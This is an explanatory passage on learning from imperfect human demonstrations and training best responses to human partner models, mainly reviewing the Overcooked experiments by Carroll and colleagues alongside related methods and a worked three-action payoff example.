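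Beliaev and colleagues also tested whether the learner could beat its best demonstrator. Three simulated demonstrators each excelled at one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator earned 0.44 on average and the learner earned 0.70. When the demonstrators acted well half the time in their weaker tasks, the best of them beat the learner, 0.90 to 0.86.

Because the model treats all error as random, a mistake that most people consistently make looks like ideal play, and someone who avoids it looks unskilled.

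Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, don't need to know who acted. Their method assumes that each recorded action lies close to one the person meant to take, and the designer chooses how close by setting a radius, Δ. The loss is

L(π) = −Σ Σ π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s)

The outer sum runs over the record, and the inner sum runs over the actions a′ within Δ of the recorded one. π̂ is the policy's distribution, rescaled so that its probabilities within that radius add up to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy puts all its probability on one action inside the radius, which need not be the recorded action. If people's joystick movements scatter around the right one, the network can learn a simple rule that passes through the middle of the scatter. When Δ is zero, the method becomes ordinary cloning.

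In a test with a real robot arm, 20 people each spent two minutes demonstrating how to hit an air hockey puck, and sometimes missed. The researchers trained four methods on samples of the combined data and tested each 50 times. The counterfactual method hit the puck more often than plain cloning and both alternatives designed for imperfect data, with p-values below 0.001. One of those alternatives, Beliaev and colleagues' method, was at a disadvantage because the data did not identify the demonstrators.

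The right radius depends on how large people's errors are. Sagheb and Losey found that performance improved as the radius Δ grew from zero, then fell as the policy became too simple. They warn that too large a radius can make the method worse than plain cloning. The method also needs a meaningful distance between actions. Joystick movements have one, because a movement can be slightly off target, but there is no such distance between fetching a plate and adding an onion.

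### Learning from the score

If most people make the same mistake, a record of the results might reveal it, but counting their actions more cleverly is unlikely to. *Filtered cloning* clones only the highest-scoring recorded runs. In the example where 60 per cent of players share a wrong move, keeping only the runs that succeeded leaves only the right move to copy. *Return-conditioned cloning* keeps all the runs but includes the final score as an input during training. After training, the developer enters a high score and the model predicts what people did in runs that earned one. Zhang and colleagues note that Decision Transformer, a 2021 method of this kind, can be prompted to outperform the best run in its data.

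In a team game, though, a high score may be due to the partner's choice. In the kitchen example, both recorded cooks fetch a plate nine times out of ten. The 10-point result occurs when the cook in the agent's position fetches a plate and the partner adds an onion, which happens in 9 per cent of games. Training only on these games teaches the agent to fetch a plate, and asking a return-conditioned clone for 10 points has the same effect. The agent then earns an average of 4.6 points with the real person. Averaging the recorded scores for each action would instead favour adding an onion, which earned 6.6 points on average.

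*Offline reinforcement learning* makes this kind of comparison over whole tasks. It needs the reward at each step and a record of what happened next, but it doesn't need to act in the environment during training. From these data it estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. A cautious version updates its estimates like this:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ × (average over next situations s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′))

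Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and b is a penalty that is larger when the record contains fewer examples of the action. Without the penalty, a rare action that once happened to go well could look better than it is. Because the estimates link one step to the next, the method can join a good opening from one run to a good ending from another, even if both runs scored so badly overall that filtered cloning would discard them.

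*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows that the extra information in rewards does not always help. If the record comes from a perfect expert and nothing else is known about the task, no method can do much better than cloning, because the main difficulty is knowing what to do in situations missing from the record. Offline reinforcement learning has an advantage when the starting conditions change after the data are collected, or when only a few situations require a precise action. For example, a robot can take many routes across a wide room, but it has to line up with the doorway. Rewards help the learner discover that most routes are good enough, while a clone keeps trying to match the expert's exact route.

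The advantage can be larger with imperfect data. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the data cover the situations a good policy would meet, the shortfall of offline reinforcement learning can grow with the square root of the effective horizon, while their bound for cloning grows in direct proportion to it. Making the task four times as long then doubles the shortfall of offline reinforcement learning and quadruples the bound for cloning. The result applies to tasks whose total reward stays bounded however long they last, such as those with a single reward for success.

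Their experiments used conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline method. The first three tasks in the table are robotic manipulation tasks demonstrated by a scripted program. For the last three, people gave the demonstrations by controlling a simulated robot hand. The noisy data included failed attempts, and there was as much of it as expert data. The figures are the percentages reported for each task.

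| Task | Clone, expert data | Offline, untuned, expert data | Offline, tuned, expert data | Offline, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Hammer (human data) | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Door (human data) | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Pen (human data) | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |

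Failed attempts were far more useful than additional perfect runs, because they show the learner which actions lead to failure. With human demonstrations, cloning and tuned offline reinforcement learning differed little compared with the variation between training runs. Tuning mattered a good deal. Before it, offline reinforcement learning scored below cloning in nine of the study's eleven comparisons on expert data.

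In Beliaev and colleagues' robot-arm comparison, however, the strongest reward-based method averaged a 50 per cent success rate on the human data, while cloning without rewards averaged 61.6 per cent. A developer with human demonstrations and a score for each run would therefore have good reason to try cloning first, unless the demonstrations include many failures or a mistake that most of the demonstrators share.

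## Training a best response to a partner model, step by step

Cloning, voting and filtering all pick from actions that people took. Best-response training can find an action that nobody in the record tried, because the agent practises with a simulated partner and learns how many points each choice earns. The common-payoff game below has such an action. The two players choose simultaneously, and the points are again invented.

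| | Person plays A | Person plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 6 |
| **Agent plays C** | 5 | 5 |

The person plays A 30 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, and never plays the safe action C. Two people could do better by agreeing on A, which would earn them 10 points every time. But B is a reasonable choice for any one player, because against a partner who plays B 70 per cent of the time, B earns 4.2 points on average and A earns only 3.

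### From recorded games to a trained agent

Carroll and colleagues began with recordings of pairs of people playing the kitchen game for about three minutes at a time. They split each game into two records, one for each cook, because the partner model only has to predict one person. This turned roughly 18,000 time steps per kitchen into 36,000 examples. For the A/B/C game, the record would be a long list of letters, with about seven Bs for every three As.

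The next step is to fit the partner model, π̂_H. Carroll and colleagues gave their clone 64 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the relative positions of the nearest onion and the other cook. They chose these by hand to help the clone generalise from so few games. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. In the A/B/C game, the clone consists of only two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7.

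The partner model then becomes part of the environment. Suppose that in situation s the agent takes action a and the partner takes action b. The rules of the game determine the reward R(s, a, b) and the probability P(s′ | s, a, b) of each next situation s′. Averaging over the partner's predicted actions leaves a problem with only one player:

R̂(s, a) = Σ π̂_H(b | s) R(s, a, b)

P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ π̂_H(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

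Both sums run over the partner's possible actions b. Yang and colleagues point out that solving this one-player problem is equivalent to finding the best response to the partner model. In the A/B/C game, the averaged rewards are 3 for A, 4.2 for B and 5 for C, so the agent plays C.

The second formula matters in longer games, where the agent's move affects what the partner does next. If the model predicts that a cook will stop when someone blocks their path, the agent can learn to keep the path clear, just as it learns to allow time for soup to cook.

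Reinforcement learning is one way to solve the one-player problem. The agent first acts more or less at random. Over many simulated games, training makes actions that led to more reward than expected more likely and the rest less likely. Carroll and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. To speed up training, they also gave the agent temporary rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and gradually reduced these to zero.

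In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well and let the model earn the points alone. In four of the five kitchens, the researchers therefore started with self-play, gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the human model, and finished with the human model as the only partner. This was unnecessary in the fifth kitchen because neither cook could deliver a soup there without the other's help.

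*Planning* is the main alternative to reinforcement learning. A planner searches ahead through sequences of moves, using the partner model to fill in the other player's action at each step. Allowing for random actions would have made the search too slow, so Carroll and colleagues assumed that the partner would always take its most probable action. This shortcut can change which response comes out best. In the A/B/C game, the planner would treat a person who plays B 70 per cent of the time as one who always plays B. The best response to that simplified partner is B, with an expected score of 6 points, but playing B with the real person earns an average of only 4.2.

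### A guarantee with four assumptions

If the partner model is exact, the best response cannot score less than a person would in the agent's place. The proof takes two lines:

J(BR(π_H), π_H) = max J(π, π_H), taken over all policies π

max J(π, π_H) ≥ J(π_H, π_H)

The first line defines a best response. The second holds because π_H is one of the policies the maximum is taken over. A greedy clone is another, so it cannot beat the best response either. The scores with the real person in the A/B/C game are as follows.

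| Agent | What it plays | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in self-play | A | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Clone that samples | A 30%, B 70% | 0.3² × 10 + 0.7² × 6 = 3.84 |
| Greedy clone | B | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 |
| Best response | C | 5 |

The self-play row applies if training settles on the 10-point arrangement. Training could also settle on B, since neither copy gains by switching away from B while the other stays. The agent would then match the greedy clone.

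The proof uses the real person's policy, but training uses a model of it. In this game the model can be fairly inaccurate without changing the agent's choice, because C is the best response whenever the predicted chance of A is between one in six and one in two. If the predicted chance is higher than that, the agent plays A and earns 3 points with the real person, which is less than either clone earns.

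The reward also has to measure what people care about. If the safe outcome is worth only 3 points to the person, an agent that plays C serves them worse than a clone would, even though the recorded score is higher.

The partner must also keep to the same policy. Suppose instead that the person notices when an agent always plays A, and switches to A permanently after ten rounds. The agent would average 3 points a round for the first ten rounds and earn 10 a round afterwards. In any match longer than 14 rounds, it would overtake an agent that always plays C, so the self-play agent at the bottom of the ranking would become the best of the four. An agent cannot learn this by training with a fixed clone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could not learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because the clone it trained with did not adapt.

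The last assumption is that training finds the best response, which reinforcement learning only approximates in complex games. The inequality holds for any fixed partner, including the model itself, so it provides a partial check that needs no human players. A true best response to π̂_H must score at least as much with π̂_H as two copies of π̂_H score together. If the trained agent scores less than that in the simulator, training has failed to find a best response.

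### Joining a habit or covering for it

How the best response deals with a habit depends on the payoffs. Without C, the agent would play B, joining the person in the lower-scoring arrangement because holding out for A would lose more points. When C is available, the agent plays it to cover for the person, giving up the chance of 10 points to avoid scoring zero.

The agent in the kitchen example also compensates for its partner's habit when it adds an onion. The recorded cooks did this one time in ten, so a clone would do it occasionally. But no clone would learn to play C, because C is missing from the record. A policy that always played C would have an infinite cross-entropy loss, and neither greedy choice nor filtering for high scores could recover the action. Best-response training finds C because the simulator includes the rules for actions that people never take. The agent therefore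 depends on those rules being right. If the simulator awarded 5 points for one of those actions when it really earned 2, no recorded game would reveal the error.

### Why mistakes cost more in cooperative games

In Carroll and colleagues' two examples, a human mistake raised the AI's score in a competitive game from an expected 3 points to 7, and lowered its score in a cooperative game from an expected 8 points to 1. In the competitive game, the AI had chosen the *minimax* move, the one with the best worst case.

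That choice is safe against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one in which each side's gain is the other's loss. Let a* be the AI's minimax move and v its worst-case score:

v = max over a of [min over b of R(a, b)], so R(a*, b) ≥ v for every reply b

The score v is the lowest that any reply to a* can produce, so an opponent's mistake can only raise the AI's score above v.

In the cooperative game, the AI assumes that the human will choose the best reply for both of them, and the inequality reverses:

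v = max over a of [max over b of R(a, b)], so R(a*, b) ≤ v for every reply b

Here v is the most that any reply can produce, so a mistake can only leave the score at v or lower it.

Against a weak opponent, a best response might score higher than minimax, despite the minimax guarantee. Minimax is also not a good substitute for predicting a partner. In the A/B/C game it picks C, which happens to suit this person, but it would also pick C with someone who plays A 90 per cent of the time. It would then score 5 points, while picking A would average 9.

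The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how far a competitive agent can get without a human model. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). It played 4.9 million games in about three days of training (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

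The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than the self-play network did, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

AlphaGo Zero eventually preferred some corner sequences that were new to Go. A strong move works in Go even if the opponent doesn't understand it, but in a cooperative game, a partner who doesn't understand a move can ruin the plan. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Hanabi agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

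Some agents trained without human models have still done well in teams with people in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the agents' individual ability rather than to coordination. A very strong player can help a team even if the others cannot follow what it is doing, as long as the game lets one player do much of what the team needs to win.

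### Where the partner model comes from

When recordings from the same task are available, the simplest partner model is a clone. Yang and colleagues made better use of a small set of recordings by first training an agent in self-play, then using its network as the starting point for the clone. They reason that people usually act more like a perfect player than a random one, so the network can learn from the recordings how people fall short of perfect play instead of learning to play from scratch. Unlike plain cloning, their method needs a simulator and a known reward to build the partner model.

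Developers without recordings can assume that people mostly pursue the reward but make random errors. The usual version of this assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, gives each possible course of action τ a probability that grows with its total reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β × total reward of τ)

The number β sets how rational the person is. When β is zero, all courses of action are equally likely, and as β grows, the person approaches perfect play.

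This model cannot adjust its predictions to a person's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who can take route A for a reward of 4, B for 5 or C for 1. With β equal to 1, the model gives B a probability of 72 per cent. If the commuter takes route A four days in a row, the model still gives B 72 per cent on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as an independent draw from the same probabilities.

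The same weakness keeps the agent from finding the best response in the A/B/C game. Suppose the model assigns A a value of 10 points and B a value of 6, which is what each earns when both players choose it. The model then chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−4β)), which is above one half for every positive β. The agent therefore responds with A and earns 3 points, the same as after self-play. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes letting β vary with the situation, so that the model can represent someone who is reliable in some and erratic in others. Lerner did not test this on human play. It would not help here, since no positive β makes B the more likely choice.

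Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative, the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, applies the formula to whole policies instead of single courses of action:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Laidlaw and Dragan treat the kitchen game as having a single player who controls both cooks. The distribution describes how people might play before anyone has watched them. Each observed action then makes the policies that favour it more likely, by Bayes' rule.

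In a simplified version of the commuter example, there are three types of commuter, each of whom takes a favourite route 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two routes 5 per cent. Their expected daily rewards are 3.9 if the favourite is A, 4.75 if it is B and 1.35 if it is C. With β equal to 1, the formula gives these types probabilities of about 29, 68 and 2 per cent. The predicted chance of route A is 30 per cent on the first day and rises to 80 per cent after a single trip by that route. Laidlaw and Dragan's calculation allows for commuters who mix their routes in any proportions, so its prediction changes more slowly, reaching 73 per cent for route A after four days.

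| Partner model | Human play needed in advance | Reward needed to build the model | Prediction in the A/B/C game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Recordings from the task | No | A 30%, B 70% |
| Boltzmann rationality | None if the reward is known | Yes | A more than half the time, whatever the person does |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | None if the reward is known | Yes | Mostly A at first, then less as the person keeps playing B |

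In repeated rounds of the A/B/C game, an agent using the policy distribution would start by playing A and switch to C once the predicted chance of A fell below one half.

A game like *Overcooked* has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. The network receives the situation and 1,000 random numbers, and each set of numbers produces a different policy. Training favours policies that score well and differ from one another. The researchers then drew 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a second network on these games to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. Both networks are trained before the system observes a person.

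Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings from three kitchens. The policy distribution adapted to each person within a single game of about three minutes, and predicted their actions nearly as well as a clone trained on other people's games. Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing.

The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks, because the cook did nothing in most of the recorded time steps, and a model can score well just by predicting this. A control model with no information about the reward appeared to rival the clone until the researchers excluded the idle steps. Without those steps, Boltzmann rationality improved but was still less accurate than the policy distribution, which was slightly less accurate than the clone.

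Laidlaw and Dragan also trained a best response to each model and tested it with a human proxy. In all three kitchens, the agents that trained with the policy distribution outscored those that trained with Boltzmann rationality. They scored almost as well as the agents that trained with a clone, without using any human recordings. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's earlier moves should have helped them adapt, but it made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train. They did not test the agents with real people.

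Both reward-based models assume that people play fairly well. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that both may fail for someone who plays very badly, so a developer who expects beginners as partners still has reason to record some beginners playing.

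## The Overcooked experiments

A best response to the actual partner cannot do worse than a clone, but developers have only a model of that partner. Carroll and colleagues tested how much of that advantage remains when the model is a rough clone, built from less than an hour of recorded play per kitchen. They paired self-play agents, clones and best-response agents with a human proxy in the same five kitchens. They then repeated the test with real people, but without the clones.

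### Five kitchens and two clones

The rules are the same in every kitchen, and a soup always takes 20 time steps to cook. Each kitchen's floor plan makes teamwork hard in a different way.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Recorded games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job | 17 |
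| Coordination Ring | The cooks travel between opposite corners and can block each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can deliver a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | The less obvious plan is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them round | 15 |

The researchers had already removed short games and games scoring below the one-cook minimum. This minimum was 220 points (11 soups) in Cramped Room and 160 points in Forced Coordination, although a lone cook earns nothing there.

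For each kitchen, the researchers trained two models: a training clone, which other agents could practise with, and a human proxy. Each model learned from half of that kitchen's games, or between six and nine games. The researchers trained five versions of each model and picked one of each by hand. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone, because a clone usually performs a little worse than the person it copies. They also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, but the human models it produced performed worse.

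In the first three kitchens, most clones scored about as much as an average person when paired with copies of themselves. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored well below that, so the proxy there is a weaker player than the people in the recordings.

Niemantsverdriet (2023), in *Improvements in Imitation Learning for Overcooked*, retrained clones on the same recordings and found them weak in the same two kitchens, so the weakness was not the result of one unlucky training run. Giving the clones less information about their partner made little difference. Adding both players' last five actions to the clones' input made them considerably worse with partners that did not play like the recorded people. Niemantsverdriet mainly blames the small size and low quality of the dataset.

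### The agents

| Agent | Partner it prepares for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy of itself | Reinforcement learning |
| Population-based training | Two other agents in training | Reinforcement learning |
| Coupled planner | Someone who follows the best joint plan | Search |
| Clone | None | Behaviour cloning |
| PPO_BC | The training clone | Reinforcement learning |
| Planner with a human model | The training clone | Search |
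| Gold standard | The human proxy itself | Reinforcement learning or search |

PPO_BC gets its name from proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and from behaviour cloning, which produced its partner.

*Population-based training* resembles self-play with a few more partners. Three agents trained in every possible pairing. After each round, the program replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best and made small random changes to the copy's training settings. The researchers included this method because an agent trained with several partners might cope better with a new one.

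The coupled planner finds the best plan for both cooks over the next three deliveries. It carries out only its own first step, observes what its partner did, and replans.

### Results with the proxy

Each test game lasted 400 time steps, about a third as long as the recorded games. For the agents that used reinforcement learning, Carroll and colleagues averaged the scores of 100 games and repeated the training with five random seeds. They also tested each agent from both starting positions.

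Self-play and population-based training produced excellent teams of AI cooks. When paired with the proxy, the same agents scored far lower and struggled even to match the clone. PPO_BC did better than the self-play and population-based agents and came closer to the gold standard. The clone usually scored between those agents and PPO_BC, the same order as in the A/B/C game.

The starting position mattered most in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the two cooks have different jobs. On one side of Asymmetric Advantages, reinforcement learning performed poorly, and PPO_BC left most of the hard work to the human model. On the other side, an agent and the proxy together outscored two AI cooks. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning had trouble learning the proxy's job. The AI pair had evidently not found the best way to play, so the self-play score is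 not a reliable upper limit in that kitchen.

PPO_BC also had an advantage over the clone unrelated to planning. The agents trained by reinforcement learning received a complete map of the kitchen, while the clones received only 64 numbers that the researchers chose. The map alone cannot explain PPO_BC's lead, because the self-play agents also had it and did no better than the clone.

### What the gap to the gold standard measures

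PPO_BC scored less with the proxy than two self-play agents scored together, partly because the proxy made mistakes and partly because PPO_BC had prepared for a slightly different partner. The gold standard separates these two causes. If π_P is the proxy's policy, π̂_H is the training clone and J_SP is the score of two self-play agents, then

J_SP − J(BR(π̂_H), π_P) = [J_SP − J(BR(π_P), π_P)] + [J(BR(π_P), π_P) − J(BR(π̂_H), π_P)]

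The left-hand bracket shows the points lost because the partner is imperfect. If self-play has found the best way for a pair to play, no agent can recover these points while the partner stays the same. The right-hand bracket, the gap between PPO_BC and the gold standard, shows the points lost because the partner model is inaccurate.

In the A/B/C game, two self-play agents earn 10 points together, and the best response to the real person earns 5. An agent whose model overestimates how often the person plays A will play A itself, and earns 3. That is 7 points less than the self-play pair earns, with 5 due to the person's habits and 2 to the model's error.

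Reinforcement learning only approximates each best response, so some of the measured gap may reflect how well training went. The gap is also likely to be smaller than it would be with a real partner. The training clone and the proxy were made from the same pool of recordings, with the same inputs and method, and Carroll and colleagues say the clone is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person.

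### Why the planner got stuck

The planners needed so much computation that the researchers could test them in only two kitchens. Two coupled planners playing together did better than two self-play agents, but a coupled planner paired with the proxy scored far below the gold standard. Much of the shortfall seemed to arise because the planner planned for a partner that moves perfectly, while people play much more slowly.

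A planner given the proxy's exact policy did well, but one given the training clone's policy did much worse, because the planner and the proxy often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game, earning little or no reward.

Carroll and colleagues trace the loops to greedy choice, which they had imposed on every agent in the planning tests to keep the search manageable. Suppose the planner and the proxy meet head-on in a passage two tiles wide. The planner's model gives a 60 per cent chance that the partner will stay in its lane, so the planner steps into the other lane to get past. The proxy's real chance of staying is 40 per cent, so under greedy choice it steps across too. They meet again in the other lane, and the same thing happens in reverse. Because neither ever acts at random, they keep stepping from side to side until the game ends.

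If the proxy had sampled its actions according to their probabilities, it would have stepped across ten times in a row only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰). The model's error of 20 percentage points would have wasted a few seconds in an ordinary game, but it became a permanent failure because both sides chose their actions greedily.

The scores may understate the damage because the planning tests ran for only 100 time steps, and the researchers multiplied the results by four to compare them with the other tests. A pair that delivered one soup before getting stuck would have scored 80 points on this scale, but only 20 in a full game of 400 steps.

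PPO_BC was trained with an equally imperfect clone and still did well. The clone acted partly at random, so PPO_BC could not learn to rely on a single prediction of its partner's behaviour.

### Sixty human partners

For the trials with people, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants aged 20 to 59 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person played in all five kitchens with only one type of agent, trained by self-play, by population-based training or as PPO_BC.

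PPO_BC scored higher than both of the other agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better one in the other two. Across all five, the type of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). If the type of agent made no difference, an F value this large would occur about twice in a thousand studies. In follow-up tests, PPO_BC scored significantly higher than self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01).

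PPO_BC paired with a person also outscored pairs of people in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and on one side of Asymmetric Advantages. The researchers suggest that PPO_BC did well there because the clone was a good model of people and the reinforcement learning had worked. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, so PPO_BC had learned to play with the wrong kind of partner and had less of an advantage.

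The statistical evidence is weaker for any single kitchen than for all five together. A conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the error bars were separate in only two of the five kitchens. The 224 in the test result is also much larger than the number of participants, which suggests that the test treated each game as a separate observation. Games played by the same person tend to be similar, so such a test can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

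Another reviewer noted that practice could have affected the results because the kitchens came in a fixed order. The order was the same for every participant, so practice should have helped the three groups about equally, but it makes comparisons between kitchens less reliable.

The result also depends somewhat on which games count. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 of roughly 300 games because the person did nothing, the game ended early, or the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. They removed between 11 and 15 games for each of the three agents. When they put the games back, PPO_BC still did significantly better than population-based training, but its lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The paper reports the overall effect in this analysis as F(2,250) = 4.10, p < .01, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about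 .018.

PPO_BC's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. The researchers guess that this is because people adapted to the self-play agents, which the proxy could not do. The agents also differed slightly between the two tests, because the researchers improved the training settings after the trials with people and updated the simulated results, but did not repeat the trials.

The researchers also used the games with people to check each agent's assumption about its partner. For each human action, they calculated the log loss of a clone and of the self-play agents. The self-play agents predicted people badly, and much worse than the clones did. The researchers counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the loss on a single action to 6.9. This mostly helped the self-play agents, which were more often confident and wrong, so the true difference was larger.

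### How the agents behaved

Carroll and colleagues describe several differences in play, though they present their interpretations as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. A self-play agent would wait for its partner to deliver the soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. PPO_BC learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

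In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually expected players to move around the ring in one particular direction for each part of the job. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. PPO_BC was more flexible. When it had a plate and a soup was waiting, it took the shorter path even if a person was in the way, but when it was carrying an onion, it tended to adapt to whichever route the person chose.

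A best response might mix leading and following in this way, since standing firm works when the partner is likely to move. But the training clone may have moved too readily, because its rule for getting unstuck soon made it do something else when an agent blocked its path. PPO_BC may have learned to stand firm partly because of this rule, which people don't follow.

In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always delivered soup by the same route. When a person was standing in the corner they needed to pass through, the agents didn't take the one extra step that would have led them around, so people learned to keep out of that corner.

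### Would a clone have done worse with people?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that planning with a human model is better than plain imitation. For real partners, they base this on an indirect argument. In some kitchens, PPO_BC and a person outscored two people. An imitator typically cannot outperform its demonstrators, so a clone and a person should score no more than two people, and therefore less than PPO_BC and a person. With π_B for PPO_BC and π_C for the clone, the argument is

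J(π_B, π_H) > J(π_H, π_H) ≥ J(π_C, π_H)

The study measured the left-hand inequality in some kitchens and assumed the right-hand one. The assumption is plausible because a perfect clone would make the two scores equal, and these clones were at best about as good as an average person. But participants who learned to work around a self-play agent's fixed routes might also have learned a clone's habits, which would have raised the clone's score.

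The score for two people is also an imperfect comparison. It comes from the first 400 steps of games that were three times as long, so the players had no reason to hurry as step 400 approached. This could have lowered their score, though the researchers expect the effect to be small. Removing the weakest human pairs had the opposite effect, raising the score that PPO_BC had to beat.

The argument applies only in kitchens where PPO_BC outscored pairs of people, and Carroll and colleagues do not claim that it did so in Forced Coordination or Counter Circuit. Having a fourth group of participants play with the clone would have tested the conclusion in all five kitchens.

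The simulated tests did include the clone, but the proxy that stood in for a human partner was itself a clone. The two clones had the same inputs and the same rule for getting unstuck, and they probably shared some errors that no person makes. PPO_BC could have learned to plan around those errors, gaining an advantage that would disappear with a human partner. The plain clone may have benefited too, because two clones of similar people tend to have compatible habits, as in Hanabi. The tests therefore probably exaggerated both agents' lead over self-play. It is harder to say whether they favoured PPO_BC or the clone.

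A reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues doubted whether the clone was a suitable comparison, since the agent's job was to collaborate with a human, not to act like one. But cloning doesn't need the simulator or the extra training, and without the comparison there would be no way to tell whether they were worth adding.

### Human habits or useful noise

PPO_BC may perform well because its training partner is random rather than because that partner resembles people. A clone acts less predictably than a self-play agent, so it takes the game into a wider range of situations. An agent trained in those situations should cope better with unexpected behaviour, whether or not its partner's errors were like those of humans. Carroll and colleagues raise this explanation but consider it unlikely.

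They point out that population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet its agents did as badly as those trained by self-play. This is weak evidence, because the population had only three agents and the worst was regularly replaced by a copy of the best, which tends to make them more alike.

The planners are a better test because a planner works out what to do from whatever situation it is in, so it cannot suffer from a lack of practice. The coupled planner still did badly with the proxy, while a planner given the proxy's exact policy did well. For planners, at least, the difference in performance came from how accurately they predicted the proxy's actions.

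A direct test would train an agent with a partner that is as unpredictable as the clone but makes errors that people don't. Laidlaw and Dragan's later experiments in three of these kitchens come fairly close. Agents trained with a partner that made random errors did worse than those trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution, so random errors were not enough. But agents trained with the policy distribution, which needs no human recordings, did almost as well as those trained with a clone. These experiments also used a proxy, so they share some of the original experiments' weaknesses.

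Carroll and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the performance that self-play agents lose when paired with people. They propose training one agent on many different kitchens, so that it would have to learn general teamwork habits that people might share. Later researchers varied the partners instead, training agents with many simulated cooks and no human data.

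## What happens when the partner model is wrong

A best response to the partner model is guaranteed to be the best response to the real person only if the model is exact. In the A/B/C game, the person plays A 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the developer has recorded only a few rounds, and by chance the person played A in 60 per cent of them. Under the resulting model, A earns 6 points on average, C earns 5 and B earns 2.4, so the agent plays A. With the real person, it earns an average of 3. A clone that samples from the same wrong model earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4.2 = 3.48, so planning around the wrong model earns less than copying it.

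The table repeats the calculation for other models of the same person.

| Model's chance of A | Best response | Score the model predicts | Real score | Real score of a sampling clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | B | 5.4 | 4.2 | 4.08 |
| 30% (correct) | C | 5 | 5 | 3.84 |
| 45% | C | 5 | 5 | 3.66 |
| 60% | A | 6 | 3 | 3.48 |
| 90% | A | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |

The clone's score falls gradually as the predicted chance of A rises. The best-response agent's score is unchanged at 45 per cent, then drops by 2 points once the prediction passes 50 per cent. Beyond that point, the clone does better only if it samples its actions, because a greedy clone of the 60 per cent model also plays A every time and earns 3 points.

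### How training finds the model's errors

Let π\* be the best response to the real person and π_B the best response to the model. The points lost by planning with the model split into three parts:

J(π\*, π_H) − J(π_B, π_H) = [J(π\*, π_H) − J(π\*, π̂_H)] + [J(π\*, π̂_H) − J(π_B, π̂_H)] + [J(π_B, π̂_H) − J(π_B, π_H)]

With the 60 per cent model, this is 5 − 3 = (5 − 5) + (5 − 6) + (6 − 3). The middle bracket is never positive, because π_B scores highest with the model. So any loss comes from the first bracket, where the model undervalues the right policy, or from the last, where it overvalues the policy the agent learned.

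The last bracket tends to be large because training favours plans that make it large. Imagine ten plans, each worth 5 points, and a model that independently values each at 4 or 6 with equal probability. The model's errors average out to zero, but the agent picks a plan with the highest estimate. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one plan is valued at 6, so the agent will almost certainly earn one point less than predicted. A clone does not compare plans, so it does not tend to pick overvalued ones in this way.

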